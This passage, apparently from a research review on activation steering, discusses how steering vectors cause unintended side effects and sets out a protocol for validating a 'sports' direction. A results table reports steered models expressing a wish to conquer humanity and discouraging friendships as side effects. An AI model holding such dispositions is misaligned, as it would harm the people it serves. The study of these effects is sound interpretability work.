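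They then computed a direction for one behaviour, such as a preference for owls, by subtracting the mean over contrasting responses, such as a preference for eagles. Steering with the owl direction made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree, and projecting out the acacia direction at every layer did not prevent this. The table shows the highest rate of the unwanted behaviour in each case.

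| Steered behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Loving acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum physics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Rubber-duck explanations | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is the maximum over many layers and strengths, with only ten responses at each setting, so a difference of ten percentage points is one response. We can be more certain that the effect exists than of its size. Without the document training, the original kind of steering produced the unwanted behaviour in 0% of responses at every setting. One plausible explanation is that later layers fill in the rest of the character.

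Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found a similar problem with the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with the original trait directions and with versions adjusted to be exactly perpendicular to each other. A language model rated the output on each trait from 1 to 5. In Llama, the average difference between steering up and steering down was 3.1 points for the intended trait, both before and after the adjustment. For the most affected other trait, the average difference fell only from 3.1 to 2.9.

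Fluency seemed to suffer. When extraversion was steered upward, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 with the mildest adjustment, although the 4.9 comes from an earlier paper. That paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), reports that making directions strictly perpendicular made steering much weaker, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found its strength largely unchanged. The side effects are more consistent than the losses in fluency and strength. Some of these side effects may also come from the rater, since a text that seems open-minded may seem agreeable too.

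*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found side effects between traits such as autonomy and persistence, even though no two of its steering vectors had a cosine above 0.086. But low overlap sometimes goes with specific steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), which uses nearly perpendicular personality vectors, steering towards "nervous" changed the related trait "careless" only 18% as much as it changed "nervous". *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) found components related to refusal inside a vector for unsafe responses, and removing them changed the model's behaviour selectively. Overlap is therefore one cause of side effects, and removing it helps when it is the main cause.

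#### From projection to subtraction

These projection studies did not test subtracting the mean of a broader control set, but their main warning probably applies to it. Subtraction leaves any real overlap in place, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent a side effect that survives projection. The vectors in *Behavioral Couplings* were already differences between two means before projection.

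The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The researchers taught the model to link owls with acacias, and few concepts in ordinary use will be linked so exclusively. The loss of fluency may not carry over either. Bhandari and colleagues attribute it to removing components that the traits share, and subtracting a control mean leaves those components in place if the control texts lack them. Subtracting the grand mean of all five traits would remove them, so it might also reduce fluency.

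The findings on reading and writing vectors apply directly, because those vectors had a grand mean subtracted. Hollowell's emotion vectors had both corrections and still showed misleading peaks, so neither correction prevents them.

### A minimal protocol for the sports direction

The sports example needs four sets of texts: sports stories, sports news, other stories and other news. The same writer or model should produce all four, and the researcher should keep half of each set for testing.

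1. Subtract the mean of the other stories from the mean of the sports stories. Do this twice with separate samples, and collect more stories if the two directions disagree.
2. Compute a story direction by subtracting the mean of the other news from the mean of the other stories. Measure its cosine with the sports direction at several layers.
3. Score the test texts in all four sets, averaging over the tokens in each. Sports news should score well above other news, while other stories should score about the same as other news.
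4. Steer the model on news prompts that don't mention sport. Rate sport, storytelling and fluency separately, and compare the results with unsteered text and with random directions of the same length.
5. If storytelling increases, project out the story direction and steer again. If the increase disappears, overlap with that direction was probably the cause. If it remains, the story direction may be incomplete, or later layers may add the storytelling themselves.

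The table shows the third step applied to the earlier two-by-two example, with romance as the other topic. It gives each set's average score under two directions, one made by subtracting the other stories and one by subtracting the mean of all four sets.

| Mean subtracted | Sports stories | Sports news | Other stories | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other stories | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| All four sets | 3.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 |

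The direction made with all four sets fails because a romance story scores more than twice as high as a match report. The other direction passes, but it still contains physical struggle. Sports stories score higher than sports news, which hints at the problem, but the four sets can't fully reveal it because only the sports stories contain any struggle. A fifth set of battle stories with the same amount of struggle would score 0.9, more than half the score of sports news.
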